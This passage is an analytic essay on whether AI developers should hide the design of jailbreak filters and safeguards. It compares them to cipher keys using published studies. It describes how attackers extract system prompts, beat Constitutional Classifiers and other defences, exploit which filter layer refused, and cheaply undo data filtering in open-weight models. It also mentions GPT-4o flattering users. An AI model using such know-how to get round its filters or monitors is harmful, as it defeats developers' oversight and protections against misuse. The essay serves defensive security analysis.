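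Developers also try to hide the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. *Just Ask* (2026) describes a test on four frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with system prompts the researchers already knew. On average, the text they recovered scored 0.719 for similarity to the original. Telling the models not to reveal their instructions lowered the average score by only 6%, and Claude's score rose slightly. Giving the models detailed descriptions of known attacks lowered the average to 0.587. Developers should therefore assume that users can learn roughly what a system prompt contains.

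A filter is harder to study this way, because it is a separate program and customers usually see only whether it blocked them.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The filters that Anthropic put on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 came from research it had published a few months earlier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one filter that checks the user's request and another that scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The paper describes the general method but leaves out some details for security.

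To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. About 183 actively took part. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them, gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, though the true figure could be nearer 3,200. None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nine reports showed that much detail on more than six questions. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

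These testers knew the architecture but still didn't fully get past the defenses. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests, and a system that refuses so many is much easier to defend. One report seemed to be a complete success, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming mistake that let the system keep sending text for a short while after the filter had flagged the answer. An attacker could have read a full description of the intended design without learning about this mistake.

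Anthropic then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The company also invited the public to spend a week in February 2025 trying to make a filtered model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web page for the challenge, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

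Anthropic pointed out that real misuse would be harder. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, and the company left the filters unchanged all week. The challenge opened on the day Anthropic announced its paper, so participants could read about the method. The earlier testers never fully broke the prototype, but the participants got much quicker feedback and presumably faced a far less strict filter, so nobody can say how much the paper contributed to the breach.

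In January 2026, Anthropic published a good deal about a successor. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheap detector that monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. The detector passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second filter, which reads the answer together with the request. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × detector + 0.45 × second filter

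Attackers know the formula for this score but can't calculate it, because they can't see the model's internal activity and don't have the trained filters. Anthropic was evidently willing to let them know the structure.

Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts on this system over 1,736 hours. They found one serious flaw, meaning an attack that worked on more than five of eight questions, and no universal jailbreak. The filter flagged only 0.05% of normal traffic. Testers of an older version had found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts, which is nearly four times the rate. The improvement is less certain than it looks, however. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 flaws on average, and the chance of finding one or none would still be

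e⁻³·⁷ × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version either. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The strongest evidence that attackers can succeed without knowing the design came a month later. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, reported an automated attack that learns only whether the filter blocked each query. It produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and got past the filter on requests to GPT-5. In May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported that the attack evaded Anthropic's latest biology filter on 92% to 100% of test queries, depending on which of three Claude models the filter was protecting. The jailbroken models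 also kept nearly all their ability. The test used only 25 questions, but the results make it unlikely that hiding the design would stop a well-equipped attacker.

The attack sets off many flags while it searches, and Davies and colleagues recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each one. Secrecy may help most here, because attackers without a copy of the filter have to search where the developer can see them.

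### Twelve published defences

Most researchers who propose a defence against jailbreaks test it on a fixed collection of old attacks that weren't designed to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections, and used plenty of computing power. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email, to make the model act against its user.

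The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the designers had mostly reported rates near zero. Two defences that changed how the model's instructions were laid out let through as few as 1% of the old attacks but more than 95% of the new ones. More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break the defences, and together they succeeded in every scenario.

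One of the 12 defences, Google's Model Armor, is a proprietary filter, and the attacks beat it more than 90% of the time. They beat two of the three published filters in the same group at that rate too, and the third 71% of the time. Model Armor's secrecy gave it no visible advantage, which weakens the argument that the other defences failed because their designers published them. But one product is a very small sample, and the attackers could see the filters' confidence scores, which makes attacks easier.

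A defence called MELON gives a more useful comparison, because Nasr and colleagues attacked it both with and without knowledge of its design. MELON checks for prompt injections by running the model a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same actions both times, MELON treats them as caused by instructions in the material the model read. The defence partly depends on the attacker not knowing about the dummy request.

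The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the MELON defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker had its paper and code. Secrecy therefore stopped 19 attacks in 100. I would have expected it to stop more, since MELON depends on a secret. This result covers only one defence on one model, and secrecy might make more or less difference elsewhere.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could survive, so they gave themselves a generous budget from the start. They cite Kerckhoffs for this approach and recommend that companies tell human testers about every defence in the system. Their study provides little evidence about how long each defence would delay an attacker.

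### What a refusal gives away

A developer can also reveal too much while the system is running. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, studied this in *STACK*. They built a system with one filter on requests and another on answers. On a set of questions about weapons, their best version completely stopped the three existing attacks they tried.

The researchers then designed an attack for layered systems. When the attacker could tell which layer had blocked each attempt, the attack succeeded on 71% of the questions and cost about $1,000 in computing. For attackers without that information, the researchers developed an attack on their own stand-in system, then used it on the real target. It succeeded on 33% of the questions and cost about $30.

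The gap between 71% and 33% is only a rough measure of how much the information helped. The two attacks used different methods, and the first used more than thirty times as much computing, so the second might have done better with more. On the other hand, the researchers chose the second attack's best attempts by checking them against the target's separate filters, which a real outsider couldn't do. They also say that this attack wouldn't work on a filter that reads the answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does.

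Claude Opus 4's service told customers which part of the system had blocked a request, and with GPT-5 an attacker could work it out. Researchers found ways past the safeguards of both, including one that worked on 79% of 100 questions about biological weapons put to Opus 4. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed some of the flaws after hearing about them.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest making every refusal look alike, whether it comes from a filter or from the model, for example by having the model write all of them. They also suggest running every filter even after one has flagged a request, because an attacker could infer from a quick refusal that the first filter was responsible. They advise developers to keep the filter models and any closely related models private, and to train the filters on private data so that an attacker's stand-in won't resemble them.

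Running every filter takes computing power, and identical refusals don't tell a biologist with a harmless question what went wrong. Keeping closely related filters private may also rule out giving them to smaller companies. OpenAI's free filters would help attackers if the filters the company uses itself were close copies of them. But a developer could follow most of this advice and still publish a description of how its safeguards fit together, because an attacker can know that a system has two filters without learning which one blocked a request.

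### Varying only what attackers know

The cleanest experiment so far comes from the ride-hailing company Uber. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that keeps AI customer-service agents to their jobs, so that a ride-booking assistant doesn't give medical advice. The filter compares each request and answer with written descriptions of what the agent should and shouldn't handle.

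The team tested the filter against attackers with three levels of knowledge. Telling them exactly which model the filter used gave them no advantage. Giving them the exact text of the filter's list of request types helped them most, but the filter still blocked more than 85% of their attacks, compared with at least 90% at the other levels. At exactly 85% and 90%, the list would increase the number of attacks that got through from 10 to 15 in 100.

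These were attacks on a customer-service filter, and the company tested its own product, so the numbers may not carry over to a filter against weapons. But the result suggests that hiding the exact list of what a filter looks for gives more protection than hiding the name of the underlying model, which seems to help very little. This is another reason to keep the nuclear agency's list of warning signs secret.

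In the MELON and Uber tests, secrecy stopped between five and twenty of every hundred attacks. This modest benefit would be worth having if secrecy had no drawbacks, but it must be weighed against the flaws that outside reviewers might find in an open design. A lower success rate also may not stop an attacker who can keep trying, since one success may be enough. Neither test measured how long secrecy delays an attacker, which is what Boak cared about.

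Comparisons like these are rare even when researchers have thought about the problem. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on another defence, distinguishes attackers who don't know that a defence exists, those who know it exists, and those who know the exact rule it uses. It tests only the first kind. The paper acknowledges this and claims no protection against the third kind, but its results don't show how much the defence relies on its rule staying secret.

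Direct comparisons of published and unpublished defences are even harder to find. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, found no rigorous comparison for computer systems of any kind. One likely reason is that nobody can see what would have happened to a secret system if its owner had published it. They offer a mathematical model instead, in which honest researchers and criminals choose which systems to search for flaws. If several people search the same system, the chance that person i finds a flaw first is

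pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / Σ w(sⱼ)

where s is a person's skill and w is a weight that rises with it.

Suppose there is one open system that is free to examine and one secret system that costs 20 to examine. An honest researcher gains 10 from finding a flaw, an equally skilled criminal gains 100, and each can search only one system. The researcher chooses the open system because examining the secret one costs more than he would gain. If the criminal also searches the open system, he has an even chance of gaining 100, so his expected gain is 50. If he searches the secret system alone, he gains 80 after the cost of examining it. So the criminal finds the flaw in the secret system, and the researcher finds the one in the open system, where the owner can fix it.

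Park and Park prove that the same pattern holds with many people and many systems, under conditions they consider realistic. I find this convincing for ordinary software, where criminals can make a lot of money from a flaw. It is less clear for jailbreaks, because many people who find one want only credit or a prize, and fixing one leaves others to find. Prizes are a form of openness in their model, so by that definition Anthropic's filters are partly open, whatever the company withholds. The model is about who finds a flaw first, so it doesn't contradict Boak's claim that secrecy slows the search.

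A developer could test that claim by telling only some testers the design and comparing the two groups' results, a comparison missing from the government institutes' work. The trial would have to be large, because testers found only one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's 2026 filter. If knowing the design doubled that rate, each group would need nearly five million attempts to have a good chance of showing the difference. The developer could get an answer much sooner by counting every forbidden question that testers got answered, rather than only the attacks that work on most forbidden questions.

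## Whether an AI system has anything like a key

Hiding a design seems to stop only a modest share of attacks on AI safeguards, but a developer who publishes one still needs something else to protect the system, as a secret key protects a cipher whose design is public.

A key has to be small enough to guard, random so that nobody can work it out from the design, and easy to replace. Keeping it secret also has to be enough to keep the system secure when everything else is public. Several parts of an AI system meet some of these requirements.

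### The candidates

Weights are the part of an AI system most obviously like a key, because companies guard them closely, but they are much larger than a key and aren't random. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to tighten security around the weights. A model with 120 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 240 gigabytes, while a 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes. The weights aren't random because they hold everything the model has learned.

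Replacing a model's weights is expensive and wouldn't undo a theft. Once an army changes its keys, the stolen ones are useless for reading new messages, but a thief's copy of a model still works just as well after the company trains a new one. Keeping the weights secret also does nothing to prevent jailbreaks, because customers can attempt those without the weights.

The filter's weights are a better candidate for a key. In January 2026, Anthropic published the formula that combines its filters' scores but kept the trained filters secret, roughly as Kerckhoffs would have advised. A filter can be far smaller than the model it protects, and the developer can retrain it. A new random key forces a thief to start again, but a retrained filter will probably resemble the old one, because filters trained on similar examples tend to miss similar things. For example, FAR.AI's attacks on a stand-in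 system also worked against the real target on a third of the questions.

Like a key, a filter's threshold is a small piece of information that the developer can change in minutes. But a threshold set to two decimal places has only about a hundred possible values, equivalent to a key of less than seven bits. The developer also can't pick one at random, because a stricter threshold blocks more harmless requests, whereas any cipher key serves users as well as any other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company uses a "safety margin", blocking some requests that it knows are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. For Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, the company made this margin much larger than before and expected users to find it frustrating.

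Hidden instructions, or system prompts, are short and easy to rewrite. But developers write them in plain language, users can recover much of the text, and a model may still fail to follow them.

Account credentials, such as passwords, most resemble keys. They are small and random, and a company can cancel one in seconds. But a password only identifies an account, which nearly anyone can open, and the company may know little about the person using it. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, requiring Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody.

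Credentials work better when few people get them. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. A stolen Mythos password would matter in much the same way as a stolen STU-III key did, and Anthropic could cancel it similarly. A company can't limit access like this for a product it wants to sell to the whole world.

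| Candidate | Small | Random | Cheap to replace | Sufficient against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher key, for comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a sound cipher |
| Model weights | No | No | No | No |
| Filter weights | Fairly | No | Fairly | No |
| Filter threshold | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hidden instructions | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Account credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if few people have them |

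### Guessing a key and getting past a filter

The last column matters most, and some arithmetic shows how far apart the two cases are. An attacker who makes 300 guesses at an 80-bit key, the length Skipjack used, succeeds with probability

300 / 2⁸⁰ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻²²

Now suppose that a filter misses 1% of harmful requests. An attacker who makes 300 independent attempts gets at least one through with probability

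1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

By this measure, the filter is equivalent to a key of between six and seven bits. Halving the filter's failure rate doubles the attacker's work, just as adding one bit to a key does. To match the 80-bit key, the developer would have to halve the failure rate about 73 times, and each halving would require better training or more refusals of harmless requests.

The 95% figure assumes the attempts are independent, and real attempts aren't. Someone who sends the same request 300 times will probably get the same result every time, so the chance of success stays near 1%. A skilled attacker changes the request after each refusal and may need far fewer than 300 tries. An attacker can't find a cipher key by gradual improvement, because with a good cipher a key that is wrong by one bit produces output as unreadable as a key that is wrong by forty.

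Account bans change the sum as well. Suppose the developer closes any account after ten blocked requests. The chance that one account gets something through first is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

and the attacker needs about 30 accounts to get back to 95%. If an account costs $5, that is $150, which won't deter anyone serious. If each account needs a different person's verified identity, it may be enough. The password is still not much of a key, but it gives the developer something to take away.

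Monitoring also helps, because even a successful jailbreak of a hosted model leaves the request in the developer's records, where somebody may notice it and fix the filter before the next attempt.

Nobody can count a filter's strength in bits, so testers have begun to measure it in money. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four frontier models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The comparison is useful because all four models were tested under the same conditions. But the estimated cost depends on the best attack the testers had, and a better one could lower it overnight. A new attack can also suddenly weaken a cipher, though this is much less likely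 after decades of public study.

### How fast a hosted filter can change

A developer that can't replace a key can still retrain the filter that blocks jailbreaks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this on six types of jailbreak and three models. They took one successful example of each type, had a language model write about a thousand imitations, and trained the filter to recognise them. Success rates fell by a factor of more than 240 for further attacks of the same types, and by a factor of more than 15 for unseen variants. The number of ordinary requests refused rose only slightly.

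These are large improvements from so few examples. Still, if a variant had worked 15% of the time, a 15-fold cut would reduce that to 1%, and 300 independent attempts would again probably be enough for at least one to succeed. The experiment also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. A careful attacker will try to make that difficult and will adapt to the new filter, whereas the test attacks were fixed.

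Companies now repair filters this way. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter with 1.7 billion parameters that its operators updated in six rounds, using failures they found in live traffic. Anthropic's Fable 5 gives a better idea of the time involved. The company launched the model on 9 June, and three days later Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a security researcher had got past its filters within 48 hours.

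The government imposed the export controls the same day, after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored the model on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Some of that time presumably went to talks with the government, so the technical work may have been quicker. But customers had no access in the meantime, and Anthropic admitted that the new filter flagged harmless coding requests more often (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). These disruptions resulted from a flaw that Anthropic considered minor, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

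Anthropic can also loosen a filter after launch. In August it retuned Fable 5's biology filter, and in its own tests the updated system passed 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026).

Some flaws may stay open much longer. In *Anthropic* (2026), published by the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, a researcher complains that ways around the company's protections that they had described in July still worked in December, and that nobody was answering emails about them. This is one person's account, and the flaws may be trivial. But a developer who receives many reports has to decide which flaws to fix first, and until recently the industry had no agreed way to make that choice.

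In June, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy the technique is to obtain. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by November the Frontier Model Forum was proposing a rating system modelled on the one for ordinary software flaws. Under Anthropic's last criterion, a jailbreak becomes more urgent once someone posts it online. Boak would have recognised the reasoning that keeping a flaw quiet gives the owner time to repair it.

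Retraining a filter can also go wrong in ways that changing a key can't. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, found that attackers can slip misleading examples into the retraining process, so that the new filter blocks harmless requests or lets harmful ones through. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that even small updates to a model can silently break filters that use its internal representations, and advises developers to retrain those filters after every update. Cunningham and colleagues add that automated tests aren't enough for a new version, because developers can end up tuning the filter to the tests. People have to attack it as well, which takes time.

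Sometimes the whole filter isn't good enough, and fixing individual jailbreaks won't help. Amodei (2026), in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had slowed down partly by pausing the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In the same passage, quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei adds that the pause delayed some launches.

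An army that wants more protection from a sound cipher can issue longer keys. Anthropic, by contrast, had to hold back its products while researchers worked on jailbreaks, and the company thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to them. Holding back a product also works only before its release.

### Weights that are already public

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't fix the copies people already have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. After outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous one. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had released that model's weights, and people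 were downloading them more than 3 million times a month.

Anyone with a copy can also run the model without its filter, and the developer has no account to ban. A list of compromised keys helped with stolen STU-IIIs, but a list of compromised copies wouldn't help here, because a copied model doesn't need to be trusted by anyone or even to connect to a network.

A safeguard meant to survive release therefore has to be in the weights. Refusal training changes the weights, but a small amount of further training can undo it. Researchers have had more success leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed biology text that could help with weapons as well as medicine. The resulting models were just as capable in general, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens (pieces of text).

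Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, call data filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. But they estimate that undoing it in the case they consider would take about ten hours on one high-end chip, which would cost about $50 at $5 an hour. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training text and knows how to use it, which would not be true of some attackers.

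Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own tests on models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. They trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Leaving out those proteins made the larger models noticeably worse at tasks involving them and left their other abilities almost intact. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this further training cost between $47 and $79.

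The cost rose roughly in proportion to model size, from about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters. If that held for a model a hundred times larger than the biggest one tested, the attack would cost under $8,000. Nobody has shown that it would hold, and chatbots may behave differently from protein models. But even $8,000 is a small obstacle for a well-funded group.

Other defences are designed to make the finished weights resist retraining. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that leading defences of this kind failed against simple methods, some of which involve no retraining at all. Claims about such defences are also hard to compare because each team tends to choose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) is meant to fix this with a common set of tests, which applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models.

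One newer technique comes closer to giving a model a key. During training, the developer confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights and then cuts that part out. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, this produces two models, one for the public and one that the developer could offer only to trusted users. The removed part resembles a key in that it is small and the public model can't use the knowledge without it, unless somebody retrains that model. But if the removed part leaks, the developer can't issue a new one that makes the leaked one useless.

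### What this means for both sides

Kerckhoffs's warning that the enemy will eventually learn the design applies to AI filters as much as to cipher machines. His remedy was to rely on a secret key that can be changed easily. A company that hosts its own model can only partly do the same, by retraining the model, monitoring its use and banning accounts.

People who want developers to publish their designs therefore can't rely on Kerckhoffs's principle alone. A published cipher still has a secret key, which is enough to protect the messages. A developer who publishes a filter's design keeps much less secret, so it needs evidence that the filter withstands attacks by people who know how it works.

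Supporters of secrecy can't simply treat a filter's design as the key either, because it makes a bad one. Many employees may know it, customers can probe it repeatedly, and replacing it could take weeks. A company that depends on keeping the design secret should at least find out how long a replacement would take, for example by giving the design to hired attackers and timing the repair.

A developer that releases a model's weights has to decide, before anyone downloads them, what the model should know, and should assume that a determined user can teach it whatever was left out.

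## How long secrets last and whom publication helps

Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that the enemy would learn how a system works, but an owner also needs to know roughly when. An owner who relies on secrecy needs it to last until the system is replaced, which might be a year for a developer's filters and two decades for an army's cipher machine. Secrecy is also less valuable if publishing the design would have helped defenders more than attackers.

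### How long the NSA kept its designs

Boak reported in 1981 that the NSA had evidence that enemies had obtained about half the types of cipher equipment in use, or the algorithms inside them. Many of these losses came only after the equipment had been in wide use for years.

Boak didn't say how old the equipment was. Suppose that each type had been in service for ten years and had the same chance p of being lost in each of them. If half survived, then

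(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5

so p is about 6.7%, and a new design would have an 87% chance of staying secret for two years. The true losses were probably higher, because a spy who photographs a circuit diagram leaves the original in the safe. If enemies really had three-quarters of the designs, the two-year figure would fall to 76%. Either might satisfy an AI company that expects to replace a filter within two years, provided it can keep secrets as well as the NSA did.

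Boak feared insiders more than burglars. An insider can keep selling secrets until somebody notices, and Boyce, the TRW employee, reportedly made at least a dozen deals. A buyer with such a source learns about changes to a design as well as the original. Boak was also disillusioned with security rules, which were hard to enforce and easy to get around, and wrote that there was "no real way to determine their effectiveness". He hoped for technical remedies such as tamper-resistant packaging. These can protect a key or a machine, but the machine's designers still know how it works.

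### Leaks at AI developers

TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026) reports that the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. Whether or not the accusation is true, a recorder would be of little use for stealing weights but could easily capture a design, because an executive can explain a training method in ten minutes.

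The same month, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. They claimed to have reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's reward programme, which Cathedral disputed. Nobody has reported that a filter design leaked. But engineers discuss unfinished designs and known faults in internal messages, so a company that secures its weights and source code may still leave a good description of its safeguards somewhere less secure.

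Most design knowledge probably leaves a developer when employees change jobs. A contract can stop a researcher from taking files to a competitor, but the researcher will still remember which training methods failed. A rival can also collect a model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, a technique known as distillation. This copies some of the model's behaviour without revealing how its developer produced it. Carlini and colleagues did recover a design detail, the hidden width of commercial models, from the models' outputs.

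These routes mostly help competitors. Someone who wants help making a poison can't hire a departing engineer and has no use for the width of a hidden layer. So a design can be common knowledge among the leading companies but unknown to most of the people the filters are meant to stop.

### Why openness may help both sides equally

In 2002, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under ideal conditions, open and closed systems are equally secure in the long run, because publishing a design helps attackers and defenders equally in finding flaws.

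Anderson borrowed his model from the study of software reliability. Each flaw has a rate ε, the average number of times an hour that a tester would run into it. If a flaw takes 100 hours to find on average, its ε is 0.01. The chance that a flaw survives t hours of testing is e^(−εt), so testers soon remove the common flaws and leave the rare ones. In a large system, the number of flaws at each rate is roughly proportional to 1/ε. This means that there are about as many flaws that take between 100 and 1,000 hours to find as flaws that take between 1,000 and 10,000. If k measures how many flaws the system had to begin with, the rate at which the remaining ones turn up is

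E = ∫ ε × (k/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = k/t

Suppose k is 10, which gives about 23 flaws in each tenfold range. After 10,000 hours of testing and repair, flaws turn up at a rate of 10/10,000 an hour, so an attacker needs 1,000 hours on average to find one. Doubling the testing to 20,000 hours doubles the attacker's average time to 2,000 hours.

Now suppose that the owner hides the design and that this makes every flaw λ times harder to find. In Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the argument, he cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If λ is 4, testers who can't see the design do only 2,500 hours' worth of useful work in 10,000 hours. They leave so many flaws that an attacker with the design could find one in 250 hours. But an attacker without the design takes four times as long, which is 1,000 hours again.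 The two effects cancel:

E = (1/λ) × k / (t/λ) = k/t

The result changes if only one side can see the design.

| Can testers see the design? | Can attackers see it? | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,000 hours |
| No | No | 1,000 hours |
| Yes | No | 4,000 hours |
| No | Yes | 250 hours |

The 4,000 hours make chosen examiners attractive. A company that allows only black-box testing risks the 250-hour outcome if a thief then steals the design.

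The table holds testing at 10,000 hours, but publication may attract more. A company that already shows its design to its own testers would gain by publishing it only if outsiders added more than 30,000 hours to the testers' 10,000. Secrecy makes little difference for a very popular product. If outsiders spend a million hours looking for flaws whether or not the design is published, the attacker needs about 104,000 hours with a secret design and 101,000 with a public one. Publication would then help the company if it increased the outsiders' hours by just over 3%.

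### What breaks the tie

Anderson didn't think real open and closed systems were equally secure. His result assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to apply, the flaws are independent, people find them at random, and the owner fixes each one immediately. He compared it to a theorem in economics that, under ideal conditions, every well-behaved type of auction raises the same revenue. In practice, small differences in the rules of European mobile spectrum auctions led to enormous differences in revenue. Such a theorem is useful because people can use it to identify which conditions to check.

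Owners often delay fixing flaws. IBM used to repair a fault in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported it. Anderson's team once gave a company nine months to fix a flaw before publishing it, which the company spent arguing about which department was to blame. In such cases publication can help defenders more than attackers, because some owners repair nothing until they face embarrassment.

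Some testers are also much better than others. Anderson found that evaluators paid by the manufacturer were often far worse at finding flaws than competitors or students seeking glory. In the early 1990s, Sky-TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the encryption. The number of hours an AI company's hired examiners work may therefore be a poor measure of how well its system has been tested.

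Flaws of the same type can be found in quick succession. Banks protected cash-machine PINs for about 20 years with special processors that few people outside the payment industry had studied, which was mostly why no attacks had been published. After researchers published the first ones in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

The number of flaws may be the condition that matters most for jailbreaks. Anderson imagined a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. Defenders who spend a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so there is only about a 0.1% chance that they have fixed the one the attacker found. Hiding the design clearly helps in this case. It still makes the attacker four times slower, and the defenders lose little because their repairs were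 hardly reducing the number of flaws anyway.

If jailbreaks are like this, the case for publishing filters so that their flaws can be fixed one at a time is weak. But testers can also find general weaknesses. The universal jailbreak that the government institutes reported to Anthropic led the company to restructure its safeguards, which presumably closed many routes at once. Publishing a design is more likely to attract reports of general weaknesses than publishing a list of blocked requests.

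Eric Rescorla, another security researcher, found that people were removing flaws from widely used software so slowly that their work might make no measurable difference. He argued that publishing and fixing flaws could even do net harm, because repaired copies become hardly any safer while unrepaired ones become trivial to attack. A company that runs its model on its own servers has no unrepaired copies to worry about, but someone who has released a model's weights does.

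### First attacks and repeated attacks

Anderson's model is about how fast people find flaws. Peter Swire, a law professor and former privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, asked when hiding a defence works. His usual example was a pit covered with leaves. The pit may stop the first trespasser, but anyone who survives or sees the fall will walk around it next time. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) concluded that secrecy works best when attackers get only one attempt, learn little from it, and can't tell others what they learned.

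Boak recounts an example from the Vietnam War. By late 1966, the United States was getting back only about half the reconnaissance drones it sent over North Vietnam. Investigators found that planners were discussing the flights over a radio link protected by a weak code. The Americans installed strong cipher machines, and losses dropped the next day. A few months later, losses rose again, apparently because the North Vietnamese had learned to recognise the call signs of the aircraft that launched the drones. New call signs helped for a few weeks. The Americans then put NESTOR voice encryption on board, and losses eventually fell from two or three drones a week to one or two a year. Like a covered pit, the new call signs worked only until the North Vietnamese had watched enough flights to find a way around them.

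Computer attackers can usually make many attempts with little effort and share the results. Swire compared them to video game players who post online how to beat a level that stumped everyone else. But in *Security & Obscurity*, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) quotes Swire's reply that repeated attacks may be impossible when a program runs on somebody else's system and the attacker doesn't have continuous access. AI companies try to prevent continuous access by banning accounts.

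Swire made an exception for surveillance. Attackers learn about a hidden pit when somebody falls in, but they can walk past a hidden camera many times without discovering it. Surveillance can therefore stay secret through repeated attacks, provided the defender doesn't reveal too much by acting on the pictures.

He also considered what happens over time, because defenders learn too. Publication helps them most when a system has many bugs, outsiders have much of the expertise, and other organisations need to know how the system works before they can rely on it. A later article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004), sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and defenders.

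| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

The labels describe typical cases. Revealing a landmine's position falls under the military label because it helps the enemy and teaches the army nothing. Information sharing is the hardest case because the same warning helps some people repair a system and others attack it. Swire thought an army could often manage without publication because it can recognise its own people and order them to adopt a better defence. Publication is more useful when there are many independent users and no way to reach only the friendly ones.

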